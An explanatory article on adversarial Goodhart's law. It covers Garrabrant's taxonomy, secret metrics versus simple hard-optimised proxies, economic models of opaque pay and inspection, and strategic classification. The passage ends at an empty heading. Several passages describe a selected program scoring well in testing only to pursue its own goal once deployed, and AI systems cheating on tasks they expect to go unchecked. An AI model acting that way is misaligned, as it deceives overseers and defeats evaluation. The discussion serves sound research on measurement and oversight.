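# Choosing a metric that others will try to game: keeping it secret, or making it simple and optimising it hard

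## What is adversarial Goodhart, and which two defences have been proposed?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop working once somebody uses it to guide decisions. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, in work on monetary management in the United Kingdom, that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse when people put pressure on it for purposes of control. The social scientist Donald Campbell similarly observed that social statistics attract more corruption the more decisions depend on them. The EA Forum gives the example of a university that promotes researchers by the number of papers they publish. Researchers respond by splitting one paper into three or placing flawed work in journals with low standards, so the count rises but the research does not improve.

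Adversarial Goodhart occurs when a measure fails because someone with aims of their own has worked out what it rewards. Measures can also fail without bad faith, because they are noisy. Scott Garrabrant named adversarial Goodhart in *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017) and tentatively proposed two defences: keep the measure secret, or choose a very simple one and optimise it very hard. Garrabrant was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the theory of AI safety, and he had both human institutions and AI systems in mind.

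V is the decision-maker's true goal, which nobody can measure directly. U is the proxy (or metric) that the decision-maker uses instead to select or reward. W is the goal of the adversary, an agent who wants something other than V and can influence which options score well on U. At the university, V is good research, U is the paper count and W is getting promoted. Gaming means raising one's score on U without raising V.

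### Four ways a proxy fails

Garrabrant distinguishes four mechanisms and illustrates each with basketball.

- *Regressional* Goodhart is the mildest. U equals V plus some noise, so whoever picks the highest U also picks a good deal of noise. Height does help in basketball, but the best player is only 6'3", and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably be worse.
- *Causal* Goodhart happens when U and V move together but pushing on U does nothing to V. Somebody who wishes to be taller notices that height goes with basketball skill, and starts practising basketball.
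- *Extremal* Goodhart happens when very high values of U occur only in unusual circumstances, where the old relationship to V no longer holds. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8'11" (2.72 m), owed his height to a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk.
- *Adversarial* Goodhart requires another agent. Aspiring professional players might just lie about their height.

*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) still cites this division as the way to separate harmless drift in a proxy from optimisation that searches for the gap between proxy and goal. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) say in *Embedded Agency*, a long essay on agents that are part of the world they act in, that the four types of failure appear roughly in sequence as optimisation gets stronger. Regressional failures come first, then causal, then extremal, and finally adversarial. A metric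 that has survived the first three may therefore still fail adversarially under stronger optimisation.

### How an adversary breaks the link

In Garrabrant's argument for the adversarial case, a decision-maker wants V and optimises U as a stand-in for it. An agent who knows this has a different goal, W, which competes with V for the same resources. The agent therefore gains by making the options with high U also the options with high W. Because W and V compete, those options stop being the ones with high V. The correlation between U and V may have been real when the decision-maker first observed it, but relying on it gave the agent a reason to destroy it.

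Suppose a funder scores proposals by U = V + X, where V is a proposal's real value and X is anything else that raises its score, such as polish or fashionable vocabulary. Two honest applicants submit proposals A and B, and then an adversary submits C.

| Proposal | True value V | Extra score X | Proxy U = V + X |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| B | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| C (the adversary's) | 2 | 8 | 10 |

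Before C arrives, the funder correctly picks A. The proxy is slightly wrong about B, but the error does no harm. Once C arrives, it wins with a score of 10, and the funder gets a true value of 2 instead of the 8 that was available. Picking one of the three proposals at random would have given 5.3 on average, so using the metric is now worse than having none. The scoring rule, A and B are all unchanged. An X smaller than 8 would also have worked for the adversary, since with V at 2 any X above 6 beats A.

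A few months after the original post, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, included the adversary in a formal model and named the model after Campbell. The system has a set of possible states, and the decision-maker (the "regulator") keeps only those where U reaches some threshold. U is again V + X, with X normally distributed. The agent, who knows what U is, first narrows the set of states by selecting for W × X. The regulator then selects on U from the remaining states.

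The agent can select for a high product of W and X, even though the product is also high when both are strongly negative, because the regulator then removes those bad states by selecting for high U. For example, two states might both have V = 5, one with W = 2 and X = 3 and the other with W = −2 and X = −3. Both have a product of 6, so the agent's filter keeps both, although the second is bad for the agent. Their U scores are 8 and 2, so a regulator with a threshold of 6 rejects the second and keeps the first, which is good for W and has a U score inflated by X.

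Manheim and Garrabrant remark that W × X is uncorrelated with W over all states and positively correlated with it only among the states the regulator selects. If W is independent of V and X, the covariance between W and W × X equals the mean of X times the variance of W, so the correlation over all states is zero only when X averages zero. They leave out this condition, and their model lets X have any mean. Under that condition, the positive correlation among the selected states follows from the same formula, because selecting for high U leaves states in which X averages above zero. Manheim's later paper on failures among several agents, *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), calls the agent's choice of metric "purely parasitic", meaning that it benefits the agent only because someone else is about to select on U.

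This version is also more general than Garrabrant's first one because it does not require W and V to compete for anything. Even if the agent is indifferent to V, the outcome is still worse for V, because the winning options get their high scores from X.

Manheim's real-world example is the electricity market. Some grids set prices and output with an optimisation program whose criteria are public. The owner of a power plant or a transmission line can schedule maintenance so that the program, while working as designed, shifts prices in the owner's favour. Enron did this legally. The method depends on knowing in advance how the program optimises.

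### When the decision-maker pays for the proxy

In Campbell's-law cases, the agent already had a separate goal, and the regulator either did not know about it or was not wary enough. Manheim and Garrabrant call these cases adversarial misalignment. They distinguish them from cases in which the regulator causes the problem by offering an incentive. Paying people for U changes their goal from W to W + U, and they then pursue U in ways the regulator did not foresee.

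They call these cobra effects, after a story about colonial India that they call "supposed". British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras, so some people bred cobras to kill them and collect it, and the country ended up with more cobras than before. In a normal cobra effect like this one, the agent finds another cause of U, labelled Y, that the regulator had overlooked or assumed to be constant, and raises U through Y. Here Y is cobra farming. In a non-causal cobra effect, the agent doesn't change how U comes about but selects hard on it, which makes the noise worse or pushes the system into an extreme region. A school that is paid by its average test score and can choose its pupils could do this by admitting only good test-takers.

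### Is "adversarial" one category?

When Garrabrant posted the taxonomy on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that "adversarial" was too broad to be much use, and that it fitted oddly with the other types because it refers to agents while they are statistical. In a later, longer post, the same reader mostly withdrew the complaint about mixed definitions and agreed that the adversarial category was worth having, but still thought it was extremely broad compared with the others and needed subdividing. The reader suggested corrupted information, where deceiving the person who keeps score is easier than doing the job, as a possible separate category.

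The objection has some merit. Manheim and Garrabrant say that adversaries produce their effects through the other mechanisms, so the label "adversarial" identifies who causes a failure, while the other three labels describe how it happens. Manheim, drafting his later paper in *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, thought the joint treatment was incomplete and too focused on one agent facing one regulator. He replaced it with five kinds of failure. Two of them, accidental steering and failed coordination, require no hostility. The other three are adversarial misalignment, feeding a victim false or filtered evidence (such as fake reviews), and tampering with the victim's goal. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* goes further and treats the gap between proxy and goal as a property of the proxy, whatever the optimiser intends. The funder's scoring rule fits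 that description, because the flaw C exploited was there before C came along.

The choice of defence, however, depends heavily on who causes the failure. Keeping a metric secret does not change how noisy it is, and Wadlow would have needed leg braces however scouts chose players. A decision-maker has a reason to hide U only when an agent responds to it, and that is enough to justify keeping the category despite its breadth.

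### People who respond, and options that compete

Adversarial Goodhart occurs in two different settings. In one, those being measured, such as employees, borrowers and universities, know or suspect that a metric governs their pay, admission or reputation, and change their behaviour to suit it. They are the options the decision-maker is choosing among, so the metric has changed the options themselves.

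In the other setting, a decision-maker searches many candidate plans, programs or designs for the one with the highest U, and adversaries supply some of the candidates. Demski and Garrabrant argue that any sufficiently rich space of options will contain some that carry out adversarial strategies, even if nobody puts them there deliberately. For instance, a search for a program that performs well may return one that is itself optimising for something other than V. Such a program could score well on U during testing only so that it is selected, then pursue W once it is in use. Garrabrant lists this "treacherous turn" as an example, along with one about the universal prior, an idealised method of prediction that weighs up every computable hypothesis. In that example, V is predicting well forever and U is predicting well so far, and a hypothesis could earn trust on U in order to manipulate the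 world later through its predictions.

Demski and Garrabrant give two reasons why adversaries inside a search are hard to detect early. First, the adversaries have no motive to start manipulating until testing is over. Second, those that the search itself generates do not appear until the search is powerful enough to find them, so seeing none under weak optimisation is poor evidence that none will appear under strong optimisation.

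An employee has to learn or guess the metric U before gaming it, but adversaries in a large search don't need to know it. A hundred of them can each submit a different kind of padding, and the search for the highest U will select the one whose padding counts towards U.

### The two defences

Before describing his defences, Garrabrant warns that avoiding adversarial Goodhart is very difficult in theory and that researchers understand very little about how to do it.

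The first defence Garrabrant proposes is to keep the proxy secret, for example by not telling employees which metrics decide their evaluations. He writes that this may avoid the problem if the adversaries are not superintelligent. His account of the problem assumes that the agent knows what the decision-maker is optimising, and secrecy removes that assumption. An applicant who does not know that the funder rewards fashionable vocabulary has no particular reason to load a proposal with it. Garrabrant adds that secrecy is "unlikely to scale" to superintelligent adversaries (agents far better than their judges at inference, planning and deception), but he gives no argument for this in the post.

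The other defence is to pick a very simple proxy and search for its maximum so thoroughly that adversaries have "no or minimal control" over which option wins, even if they know the proxy. In Garrabrant's example, the decision-maker searches for a plan to reach Mars as fast as possible. Any plan carrying baggage (something extra that serves W) would then "maybe" lose to the same plan without it. Garrabrant writes that this defence is "not a good plan", just the only one he has.

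His examples suggest using secrecy with employees, who respond to a metric, and a simple proxy in a search whose candidates may be hostile. Optimising a simple proxy hard is the opposite of his advice for extremal Goodhart, which is to choose an option with a high U but not so high that it falls outside familiar conditions. He also observes that an adversary can manipulate a few worlds with extreme values of U more easily than all worlds at once, and very hard optimisation ends up in those few extreme worlds.

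## Why would hiding a metric reduce gaming?

The employer in Garrabrant's example of secrecy hides the criteria, but a decision-maker can hide other things instead. The publisher of a ranking can reveal the criteria but not their weights. An examiner usually publishes the syllabus and keeps the questions secret. Traffic police publish the speed limit and hide only where and when they will check it.

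*Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) lists remedies for gaming, three of which involve hiding something: secret metrics, randomisation and post hoc specification. The list also includes using several measures, combining them into a single score, adding human judgement, rewarding people for reaching a standard instead of for the highest score, and abandoning measurement. Secret metrics cover hidden criteria and hidden test items. Randomisation and post hoc specification can apply to the choice of criteria or to their weights. Economists have separately studied the timing of inspections, which is not on the list.

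Manheim recommends secrecy only if people understand the goal without seeing the metric, since a student who does not know the subject of an exam has nothing to study. The metric must also be hard to guess. Secrecy is most useful when the designers have looked for ways people could cheat and found weaknesses they cannot easily fix. In an earlier version, *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (2020), Manheim adds that a metric is harder to hide when people can see the data being collected.

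A secret metric already exists, so somebody could leak it. If the decision-maker instead draws the metric's weights at random later, they can publish everything else in advance, and until the draw there is nothing to leak. But random weights fit V less well than carefully chosen ones, and people may find them unfair.

Post hoc specification means choosing the metric after everyone has acted. The decision-maker can then look for gaming and disregard or punish it. But this lets a manager pick whichever metric justifies a decision already made, and people wait longer for feedback. Manheim suggests limiting the choice to dropping or reweighting parts of a score announced in advance, or giving the choice to an uninvolved third party. A decision-maker can also combine post hoc specification with randomisation by committing beforehand to a random draw that takes place afterwards.

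### From civil-service exams to hospitals

Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, trace the argument for hiding a metric back to Jeremy Bentham. Writing about civil service examinations in 1830, Bentham argued that candidates who could not know which part of the field would be tested would have to learn every part equally well.

Bevan and Hood made a similar argument in the *British Medical Journal* in 2004, when National Health Service organisations in England were gaming published lists of precisely defined performance indicators. They proposed "more randomness in the assessment of performance, at the expense of transparency", and compared this to an unseen exam, where the safest course is to study the whole syllabus. Their argument relied on hospitals being risk-averse as well as uncertain about what would be assessed.

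Ederer and colleagues also give the example of American law schools. The magazine *U.S. News* published the weights in its law school ranking, including 40% for perceived quality and 25% for selectivity. Some schools cut their full-time intake to raise the median admission score, and some created make-work jobs for their graduates to improve their employment figures. In 2010 the magazine signalled that it would become less open about its method.

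But Bentham's argument is incomplete, because a candidate who does not know which half of the syllabus will be examined could study one half thoroughly and hope it is the half chosen.

### A worker with ten hours

Suppose a worker divides ten hours between two tasks, spending h1 hours on task 1 and h2 on task 2. The employer's true goal is V = √(h1 × h2), so V is zero if either task gets no time. The worker normally produces one unit of output an hour. The worker's pay, U, is one unit for each unit of output on only one of the tasks.

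If the employer announces which task counts, the worker spends all ten hours on it, and V is 0. Suppose instead that the employer picks the task by flipping a fair coin and keeps the result secret until the work is done.

| Rule | Worker | Hours on tasks 1 and 2 | Average pay | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer announces task 1 | Any | 10 and 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Secret fair coin | Logarithmic utility | 5 and 5 | 5 | 5 |
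| Secret fair coin | Risk-neutral, 1% better at task 1 | 10 and 0 | 5.05 | 0 |

A worker with logarithmic utility gets the same satisfaction from each doubling of pay, so losing a given amount hurts more than gaining it helps. This worker maximises ½ ln h1 + ½ ln h2, which is highest when the hours are split 5 and 5. An 8 and 2 split also pays 5 on average, but this worker values that gamble the same as a guaranteed 4.

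A risk-neutral worker cares only about average pay, so one who is even 1% better at task 1 will spend all ten hours on it, since average pay is then 5.05 instead of 5. Both workers know equally little about the coin, so the difference between them comes from risk aversion, not from ignorance alone. A risk-neutral worker who was equally good at both tasks would have no reason to choose 5 and 5 over any other split.

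The example favours the coin, because with logarithmic utility the value of the gamble to the worker happens to equal V for every split. A less risk-averse worker divides their time less evenly. If utility is the square root of pay and the worker is twice as productive at task 1, the best split is about 6.7 hours and 3.3 hours, and V is about 4.7. The worker must also be unable to guess the result of the coin toss.

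### Two tasks and a coin toss

Ederer and colleagues study the same mechanism in a more general model that includes what the employer has to pay for it. They build on Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), which examines employees whose tasks compete for their effort. Raising the reward for one task draws effort away from the others, which can explain why an employer might pay a fixed wage even when good measures of output are available.

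In the two-task model, a worker chooses efforts e1 and e2. The employer sees only a noisy measure of each, x1 and x2, and the pay formula must be linear in those measures. V is higher when the efforts are balanced:

V = (δ × smaller effort + larger effort) / (δ + 1)

The number δ is at least 1 and measures how much the employer values balance. At δ = 1, V is the average of the two efforts, and as δ grows, V approaches the smaller effort. No contract can refer to V directly, because nobody can verify it.

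The worker finds one task easier than the other, and a unit of effort on the harder task counts λ times as much towards the cost of effort. Only the worker knows which task is easier. The employer knows λ and thinks each task is equally likely to be the easier one. The worker is risk-averse, to degree r.

If the employer announces that both tasks pay the same rate, the worker puts all the effort into the easier one. The employer would have to pay λ times as much for the harder task to make the worker willing to do both, but does not know which task is harder.

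Letting the worker choose between two contracts fails too. Suppose λ is 1.2 and task 1 is easier for this worker. One contract pays 1 for task 1 and 1.2 for task 2, which would make this worker willing to do both. The other pays 1.2 for task 1 and 1 for task 2. The worker takes the second because it pays more for the easier task, and does only task 1. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of announced linear contracts can get both kinds of worker to put effort into both tasks.

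The opaque scheme uses two linear rules and a fair coin:

- Heads: pay = α + βx1 + kβx2
- Tails: pay = α + βx2 + kβx1

Here α is a fixed payment, β is the rate for the favoured task, and k, which lies between −1 and 1, sets how much the other task counts. The worker knows both rules and the odds, but not the result of the toss.

Apart from noise, pay under heads differs from pay under tails by β(1 − k)(e1 − e2). The worker therefore controls the size of the gamble. Equal efforts remove it completely, while a large gap makes pay depend heavily on the coin. A risk-averse worker narrows the gap as a kind of insurance, up to the point where more insurance would cost too much extra effort. When the worker puts some effort into both tasks, the gap satisfies:

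exp[rβ(1 − k) × gap] = (λ − k) / (1 − kλ)

The gap shrinks as r grows and as λ approaches 1. With λ = 1.2, β = 1, k = 0 and δ = 3, the model gives these values:

| Risk aversion r | Effort on easier task | Effort on harder task | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.306 | 0.124 | 0.169 |
| 4 | 0.231 | 0.186 | 0.197 |

With these numbers, a worker whose r is below about 0.4 does only the easier task, coin or no coin.

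Unless the worker puts exactly equal effort into both tasks, the coin toss leaves some risk in the worker's pay, and the employer has to pay the worker to accept it. Weighting the tasks unequally also makes pay more sensitive to noise in a single measure, so an employer who lowers k gets more balanced effort but loses some of the benefit of averaging the two measures.

### When opacity loses and when it wins

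Ederer and colleagues prove that an announced contract beats the coin toss under any one of three conditions:

- The worker has no private information that matters, because the employer knows which task is easier or because both are equally easy. (When both are equally easy, the proof also requires that the noise in the two measures is not perfectly correlated.)
- The worker is not risk-averse enough for the coin to produce effort on both tasks.
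- The employer's preference for balance is no stronger than the worker's preference for the easier task, meaning that δ is at most λ.

In each case an announced contract can get the same total effort, weighted by its cost, while exposing the worker to less risk.

They also find three environments in which the coin toss, with its weights chosen well, beats every announced linear contract. All three require that the employer values balance enough to pay for it:

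- The worker's hidden preference between the tasks is very slight (λ just above 1).
- The worker is very risk-averse and the measures contain very little noise.
- Averaging the two measures would hardly reduce risk anyway, because their noise is almost perfectly correlated or very small.

In these environments the employer does almost as well as if the worker's preference were public. The difference from announced contracts is most striking when the preference is slight. As λ rises above 1, the employer's payoff falls gradually with the coin but drops suddenly with announced contracts, because under those contracts even a tiny preference makes at least one kind of worker put all their effort into one task.

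The proofs cover extreme cases, but numerical calculations for moderate values give similar results. The coin does better when the worker is more risk-averse, when λ is smaller, when δ is larger, and when the noise is smaller or more correlated.

The case for secrecy in this model depends on restricting the employer to linear pay. If the employer could use any formula, an announced nonlinear contract would give the worker the same incentives as the coin at a lower cost. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge this, but defend linear rules as easier to describe and understand, and less dependent on exact knowledge of the worker.

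The worker does not need to trust the employer to toss the coin fairly. If the employer chooses the odds at the same time as the worker chooses efforts, the outcome is the same. If the employer waits to see the results and then picks a rule, which is a form of post hoc specification, the worker spreads effort even more evenly across tasks, because concentrating on one task makes the employer less likely to pick the rule favouring it. In an earlier version of the article, the employer did at least as well this way as with the coin. Manheim's worry about unfair discretion remains, since the model assumes that workers foresee how the employer will use that discretion and accept the contract anyway.

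### When announcing works better

In *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (2004), the economist Edward Lazear reached a different condition for secrecy by asking whether police should tell drivers where they are patrolling. His model has Z miles of road and G police officers, each of whom can patrol one mile. A driver gains b from speeding on a mile and pays a fine K if caught.

If the locations are secret, the expected fine on any mile is KG/Z. Drivers speed everywhere if this is less than b and nowhere if it is more. If the police announce their locations, drivers obey the law on the G patrolled miles and speed on the rest, as long as the fine is larger than the gain. Announcing is therefore better when:

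KG/Z < b < K

For example, suppose drivers gain 10 from each mile they speed on a 100-mile road, each officer covers one mile, and the fine is 50. With 10 officers in secret locations, the expected fine per mile is only 5, so drivers speed on all 100 miles. Announcing the locations would at least stop speeding on 10 of them. With 30 officers, the expected fine is 15, so secrecy stops speeding everywhere, while announcing the locations would leave drivers free to speed on 70 miles. Secrecy becomes the better choice at 20 officers, where the expected fine equals the gain from speeding.

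Lazear applies the same reasoning to exams. Items of knowledge replace the miles of road, questions replace the patrols, and b is the effort of learning an item. Students who learn easily will study everything for an unpredictable exam. Those who find learning very hard may give up and study nothing, so they learn more if the teacher tells them what will be on the exam. Lazear concludes that tests should be clearly defined for younger children and can be more open-ended for advanced students.

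The answer can also depend on V, such as whether a tax authority wants honesty or revenue. When the authority has few auditors, announcing which items it will audit deters more fraud, but keeping them secret brings in more money because the fines are larger than the unpaid tax.

Lazear's result does not depend on risk aversion, because his drivers only compare an expected fine with the gain from speeding. Secrecy can still deter speeding on every mile because speeding on one mile does not affect the value of speeding on another. The ten-hour worker, however, has one hour less for task 2 for every hour spent on task 1. A hidden check can deter risk-neutral people from separate offences, but it gives them no reason to divide limited effort evenly.

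Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, give another argument for announcing inspections. Imagine 100 people, half of whom would never commit a crime and half of whom would unless they were certain to be caught. Half of each group has brown eyes. The police can check 50 people. If they check at random, everyone has a 50% chance of being checked, nobody in the second group is deterred, and the crime rate is one half. If the police instead announce that they will check everyone with brown eyes, the crime rate falls to one quarter.

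This works only if people cannot easily move out of the group under inspection. Eeckhout and colleagues apply the theory to Belgian police who announced the place and approximate time of radar speed checks, using data on 6.5 million cars from 2000 to 2003. They estimate that the lives saved by a little more enforcement were worth about as much as it cost. Hiding the time of an inspection is therefore not always the best use of a small number of inspectors.

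### Vagueness that has nothing to do with gaming

An employer may also profit from an opaque pay scheme without reducing gaming. *Opaque Contracts* (Haupt and Hitzig, 2023) describes a firm that has two divisions of equal size and pays a bonus to employees who meet a target. Meeting the target is worth 1 to the firm in either division. A bonus costs the firm its face value in Division 0 but a quarter of that in Division 1, because of differences in taxes and administrative costs.

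In the version with risk-neutral employees, each employee's effort equals the bonus they expect. If the firm is open about bonuses, it does best by setting them at ½ in Division 0 and 2 in Division 1, which gives it a payoff of ½ × ½ × (1 − ½) + ½ × 2 × (1 − ½) = 5/8.

The firm could instead tell everyone that the average bonus is 2, and then pay 0 in Division 0 and 4 in Division 1. The statement is true, and everyone works as if expecting 2. The payoff rises to ½ × 2 × (1 − 0) + ½ × 2 × (1 − 1) = 1. (Effort is meant to be the probability of meeting the target, which cannot be 2. Halving the value of a met target fixes this and leaves the proportional gain unchanged.)

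The gain comes from employees in Division 0 working for a bonus they will never get. The gain disappears if they realise that the bonus depends on their division. Haupt and Hitzig assume that employees take the firm's statement at face value because there are too many possible factors for them to work out.

Risk aversion reduces the advantage of opacity here, whereas it increases it in the coin-toss model. When the employees are risk-averse, a similar scheme raises the payoff only from about 0.58 to 0.60, and the advantage tends to zero as risk aversion grows. These employees choose only how hard to work, so uncertainty makes the bonus less attractive without pushing them towards a better balance between tasks. A firm's preference for a secret metric is therefore weak evidence that secrecy makes the metric track V better.

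### Does an AI system have anything like risk aversion?

These models describe people and organisations, for which risk aversion is often a reasonable assumption, but it is a less obvious one for AI systems. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system towards behaviour that earns reward, usually aims for the highest average reward. A system that pursued this perfectly would act like the risk-neutral worker. If a developer secretly drew one of two tests and the system could gain slightly more on test 1, it would put all its limited capacity into test 1. Real systems trained this way do not necessarily pursue average reward, so their response would have to be tested.

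Even a risk-averse system might have little reason to balance its effort between the two tasks if training repeated the draw thousands of times. The ten-hour worker's result depends on a single toss, but over many tosses good and bad luck largely cancel out. The secret draw then becomes almost the same as an announced rule that weights both tasks equally.

Ederer and colleagues also point out that the coin toss gives even a risk-averse worker no insurance motive when rewards are pass-or-fail and effort changes only the chance of success, not the level of performance. Many AI tasks have this form, such as writing code that either passes its tests or fails.

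Even a risk-neutral worker would spread their hours across tasks if each additional hour on a task produced less than the one before. But that worker would do the same under an announced rule with equal weights, so the only benefit of the secret draw would be not having to measure both tasks. A developer could also reward balance directly, for example by scoring a system on its worst task. This works without secrecy but requires measuring every task.

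Lazear's kind of deterrence looks more promising for AI because it does not require risk aversion. Suppose a developer gives a system many separate tasks, wants it not to cheat on any of them, and can check only some. If the system maximises average reward and cannot tell which tasks the developer will check, it has a reason not to cheat on any task as long as the chance of a check times the penalty exceeds the gain from cheating.

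## What happens when those being judged work out part of the hidden metric?

The worker with ten hours split them evenly because the coin was fair and the worker had no information about how it would land. Suppose a rumour now leads the worker to believe that task 1 will count with probability p. With logarithmic utility, the worker maximises p ln h1 + (1 − p) ln h2 by spending 10p hours on task 1 and the rest on task 2, so V is 10√(p(1 − p)).

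| Belief p that task 1 counts | Hours on tasks 1 and 2 | V |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 and 5 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 6 and 4 | 4.9 |
| 0.8 | 8 and 2 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 9 and 1 | 3 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 and 0.1 | 1 |

A weak hint does little harm, and most of the loss comes as the worker approaches certainty. A false rumour does harm too, because V depends only on how the worker divides the hours. A worker who is 90% sure of the wrong task also produces a V of 3.

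People look for hints about how a secret metric works. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of credit scores. The formulas are secret, but the internet is full of advice on raising a score, and a crowdsourced project in Germany collected data from volunteers to reverse-engineer the score of the credit agency SCHUFA.

### Publishing the rule and planning for the response

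In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) wrote that secrecy "is not a robust solution" to gaming, because a rule may leak and outsiders can often learn it from its decisions. They therefore asked how well a judge can do when everyone knows the rule. In their school admissions example, the number of books in a household predicts how well a child does at school, but parents who know that a school counts books can buy ones they never read.

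In the model, the judge publishes a rule U that accepts or refuses each applicant. Applicants can then change their features at a cost, and they do so if acceptance is worth more to them than that cost. V is whether the applicant was qualified before changing anything, and the judge wants U to match V as often as possible.

Suppose applicants are qualified if their score is above 50, and acceptance is worth the effort of raising a score by up to 10 points. If the judge publishes a pass mark of 50, everyone who starts above 40 passes. If the judge publishes a pass mark of 60 instead, everyone who starts above 50 passes and nobody below 50 finds it worthwhile to try, so the judge makes no mistakes. But qualified applicants who start between 50 and 60 now have to game the metric to get a place they already deserved.

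Finding the best rule is harder when applicants have many features. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that comes arbitrarily close to the best possible accuracy when costs are "separable", as in the books example, where going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of the extra 50. For general costs, they prove that even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method. They tested the algorithm on review spam from the Brazilian social network Apontador. It beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed only a little and the judge's estimate of their costs was far off.

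Gaming never changes V in this model, because applicants are either qualified or not before they see the rule, so hiding the pass mark can only change whom the judge accepts. Hiding the metric from the ten-hour worker, however, can improve the worker's output, because hours spent on a neglected task are valuable in themselves.

### How a nearly correct guess can go badly wrong

Ghalme and colleagues keep the same game but hide U. Each applicant sees the features of m other people and the judge's decisions about them, uses these to estimate the rule, and responds to the estimate. The "price of opacity" is the judge's error rate when applicants respond to their estimates, minus the error rate when they respond to the published rule. If it is positive, the judge would make fewer errors by publishing the rule.

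Suppose the scores in the pass-mark example follow a normal distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. The judge hides the pass mark of 60, and applicants guess 59. Everyone between 49 and 59 raises their score to 59, and anyone between 59 and 60 keeps their score. The judge refuses them all, including every qualified applicant who started below 60. The guessed and true pass marks give different results for only 1.3% of the original scores, yet the judge wrongly refuses 48% of all applicants.

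Guessing too high does much less damage. If applicants guess that the pass mark is 61, those between 50 and 51 decide that reaching it isn't worth it, and the judge wrongly refuses about 8% of applicants. Every other qualified applicant overshoots the real pass mark and gets in.

Ghalme and colleagues use the term *enlargement set* for the people whose result depends on whether they know the rule. This set can be far larger than the set of scores on which the guess and the rule disagree, because applicants who respond to a rule move only as far as its boundary. A large share of them therefore end up in the narrow strip where a small error in the guess changes the result.

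Nobody in the enlargement set benefits from secrecy. Applicants who know the rule will always pass if passing is worth the changes it requires, so a wrong guess about the rule can only turn an acceptance into a refusal. That refusal improves accuracy if the applicant is unqualified and reduces it if the applicant is qualified. The price of opacity is therefore the share of applicants who are qualified and in the enlargement set, minus the share who are unqualified and in it.

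Secrecy must add error if the enlargement set contains more than twice as many people as the published rule misclassifies. The published rule would wrongly accept every unqualified person in the set, so they can't outnumber its total mistakes, and more than half the set must be qualified. For example, if the published rule misclassifies 10 of every 100 applicants and the set contains 25, at most 10 of those 25 are unqualified and at least 15 are qualified, so secrecy adds at least 5 percentage points of error.

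### Simulated applicants and real loan requests

Ghalme and colleagues first simulated applicants with normally distributed scores, much like those in the pass-mark example. When each applicant saw only a few decisions, the price of opacity was about 0.5, meaning secrecy added about 50 percentage points of error. It fell to about 0.3 at around 100 observed decisions and then levelled off, although applicants' estimates of the rule were already very accurate after about 30 decisions.

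In a related simulation with one feature, the price was about 0.35 in roughly half the runs and zero in the rest, as one would expect if about half the guesses were slightly too low and half slightly too high. The price was still large when applicants had many features.

The other experiment used 20,222 loan requests from the American peer-to-peer lending site Prosper. The judge used Hardt and colleagues' algorithm with six features that borrowers could change, such as the amount requested and the number of credit inquiries. An ordinary classifier was 84% accurate when no borrowers gamed it, and the judge was about as accurate when simulated borrowers knew its rule. Secrecy added about 9 percentage points of error when borrowers had to estimate the rule from a small number of decisions, and about 4 points when each borrower saw 4,096. With that many decisions, most borrowers who changed their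 features did so in the right direction, but many did not change them enough to cross the decision boundary.

When borrowers had seen few decisions, the judge refused roughly half of the qualified ones, even though they would have passed under the published rule. About half of all borrowers counted as qualified, so these refusals would add about 25 percentage points to the error rate. The net increase was only about 9 points, so secrecy must also have kept out many borrowers whom the judge would otherwise have wrongly accepted. Secrecy reduced gaming, but it caused more errors by excluding qualified borrowers than it prevented.

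These results show how the model behaves on realistic data, but not how real borrowers respond to secrecy, because the borrowers' changes were simulated. They also don't show whether the judge picked people who would repay, because "qualified" meant that Prosper had given the borrower a credit grade of B or better.

Borrowers could also protect themselves by going a little further than their estimate required. An applicant who guesses a pass mark of 59 but aims for 60 to be safe passes. Ghalme and colleagues tested such margins and found that closing the gap took both about 1,000 observed decisions and a margin equal to 10% of the most a borrower would be willing to spend. *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning* (2025) draws a related distinction between "naive" applicants, who treat a noisy signal of the rule as the truth, and "Bayesian" applicants,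 who combine it with what they already believed.

### When hiding the rule reduces mistakes

The price of opacity can also be negative. In the pass-mark example, a mark of 55 is too low. If the judge publishes it, everyone above 45 gets in, including the unqualified applicants between 45 and 50, who make up 34% of all applicants. If the judge hides it and applicants guess 57, those below 47 don't try to raise their scores, and wrongful acceptances fall to about 23%. Ghalme and colleagues found a similar case in a simulation with a mixture of two normal distributions, where the price stayed clearly negative however many decisions applicants saw.

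Their comparison also puts secrecy at a disadvantage, because the judge hides the rule but still uses one designed for applicants who know it, which Ghalme and colleagues call being "optimistic". A judge who knew that everyone would guess 59 could secretly lower the pass mark from 60 to 59. The judge would then wrongly pass only the unqualified applicants between 49 and 50, and the error would fall from 48% to about 8%. Ghalme and colleagues prove that a judge who knows how applicants' guesses depend on the rule can learn a good rule for them. But a judge who hides the rule usually does not know what applicants will guess, and publishing it removes that uncertainty.

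An earlier measure, from Akyol, Langbort and Başar's *Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning* (2016), divides the judge's cost under a public rule by the cost under a hidden one. It makes secrecy look better by assuming that people can act strategically only when the rule is public. Ghalme and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion in many cases because applicants in their model still respond to a hidden rule, but less accurately.

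### Revealing part of the rule

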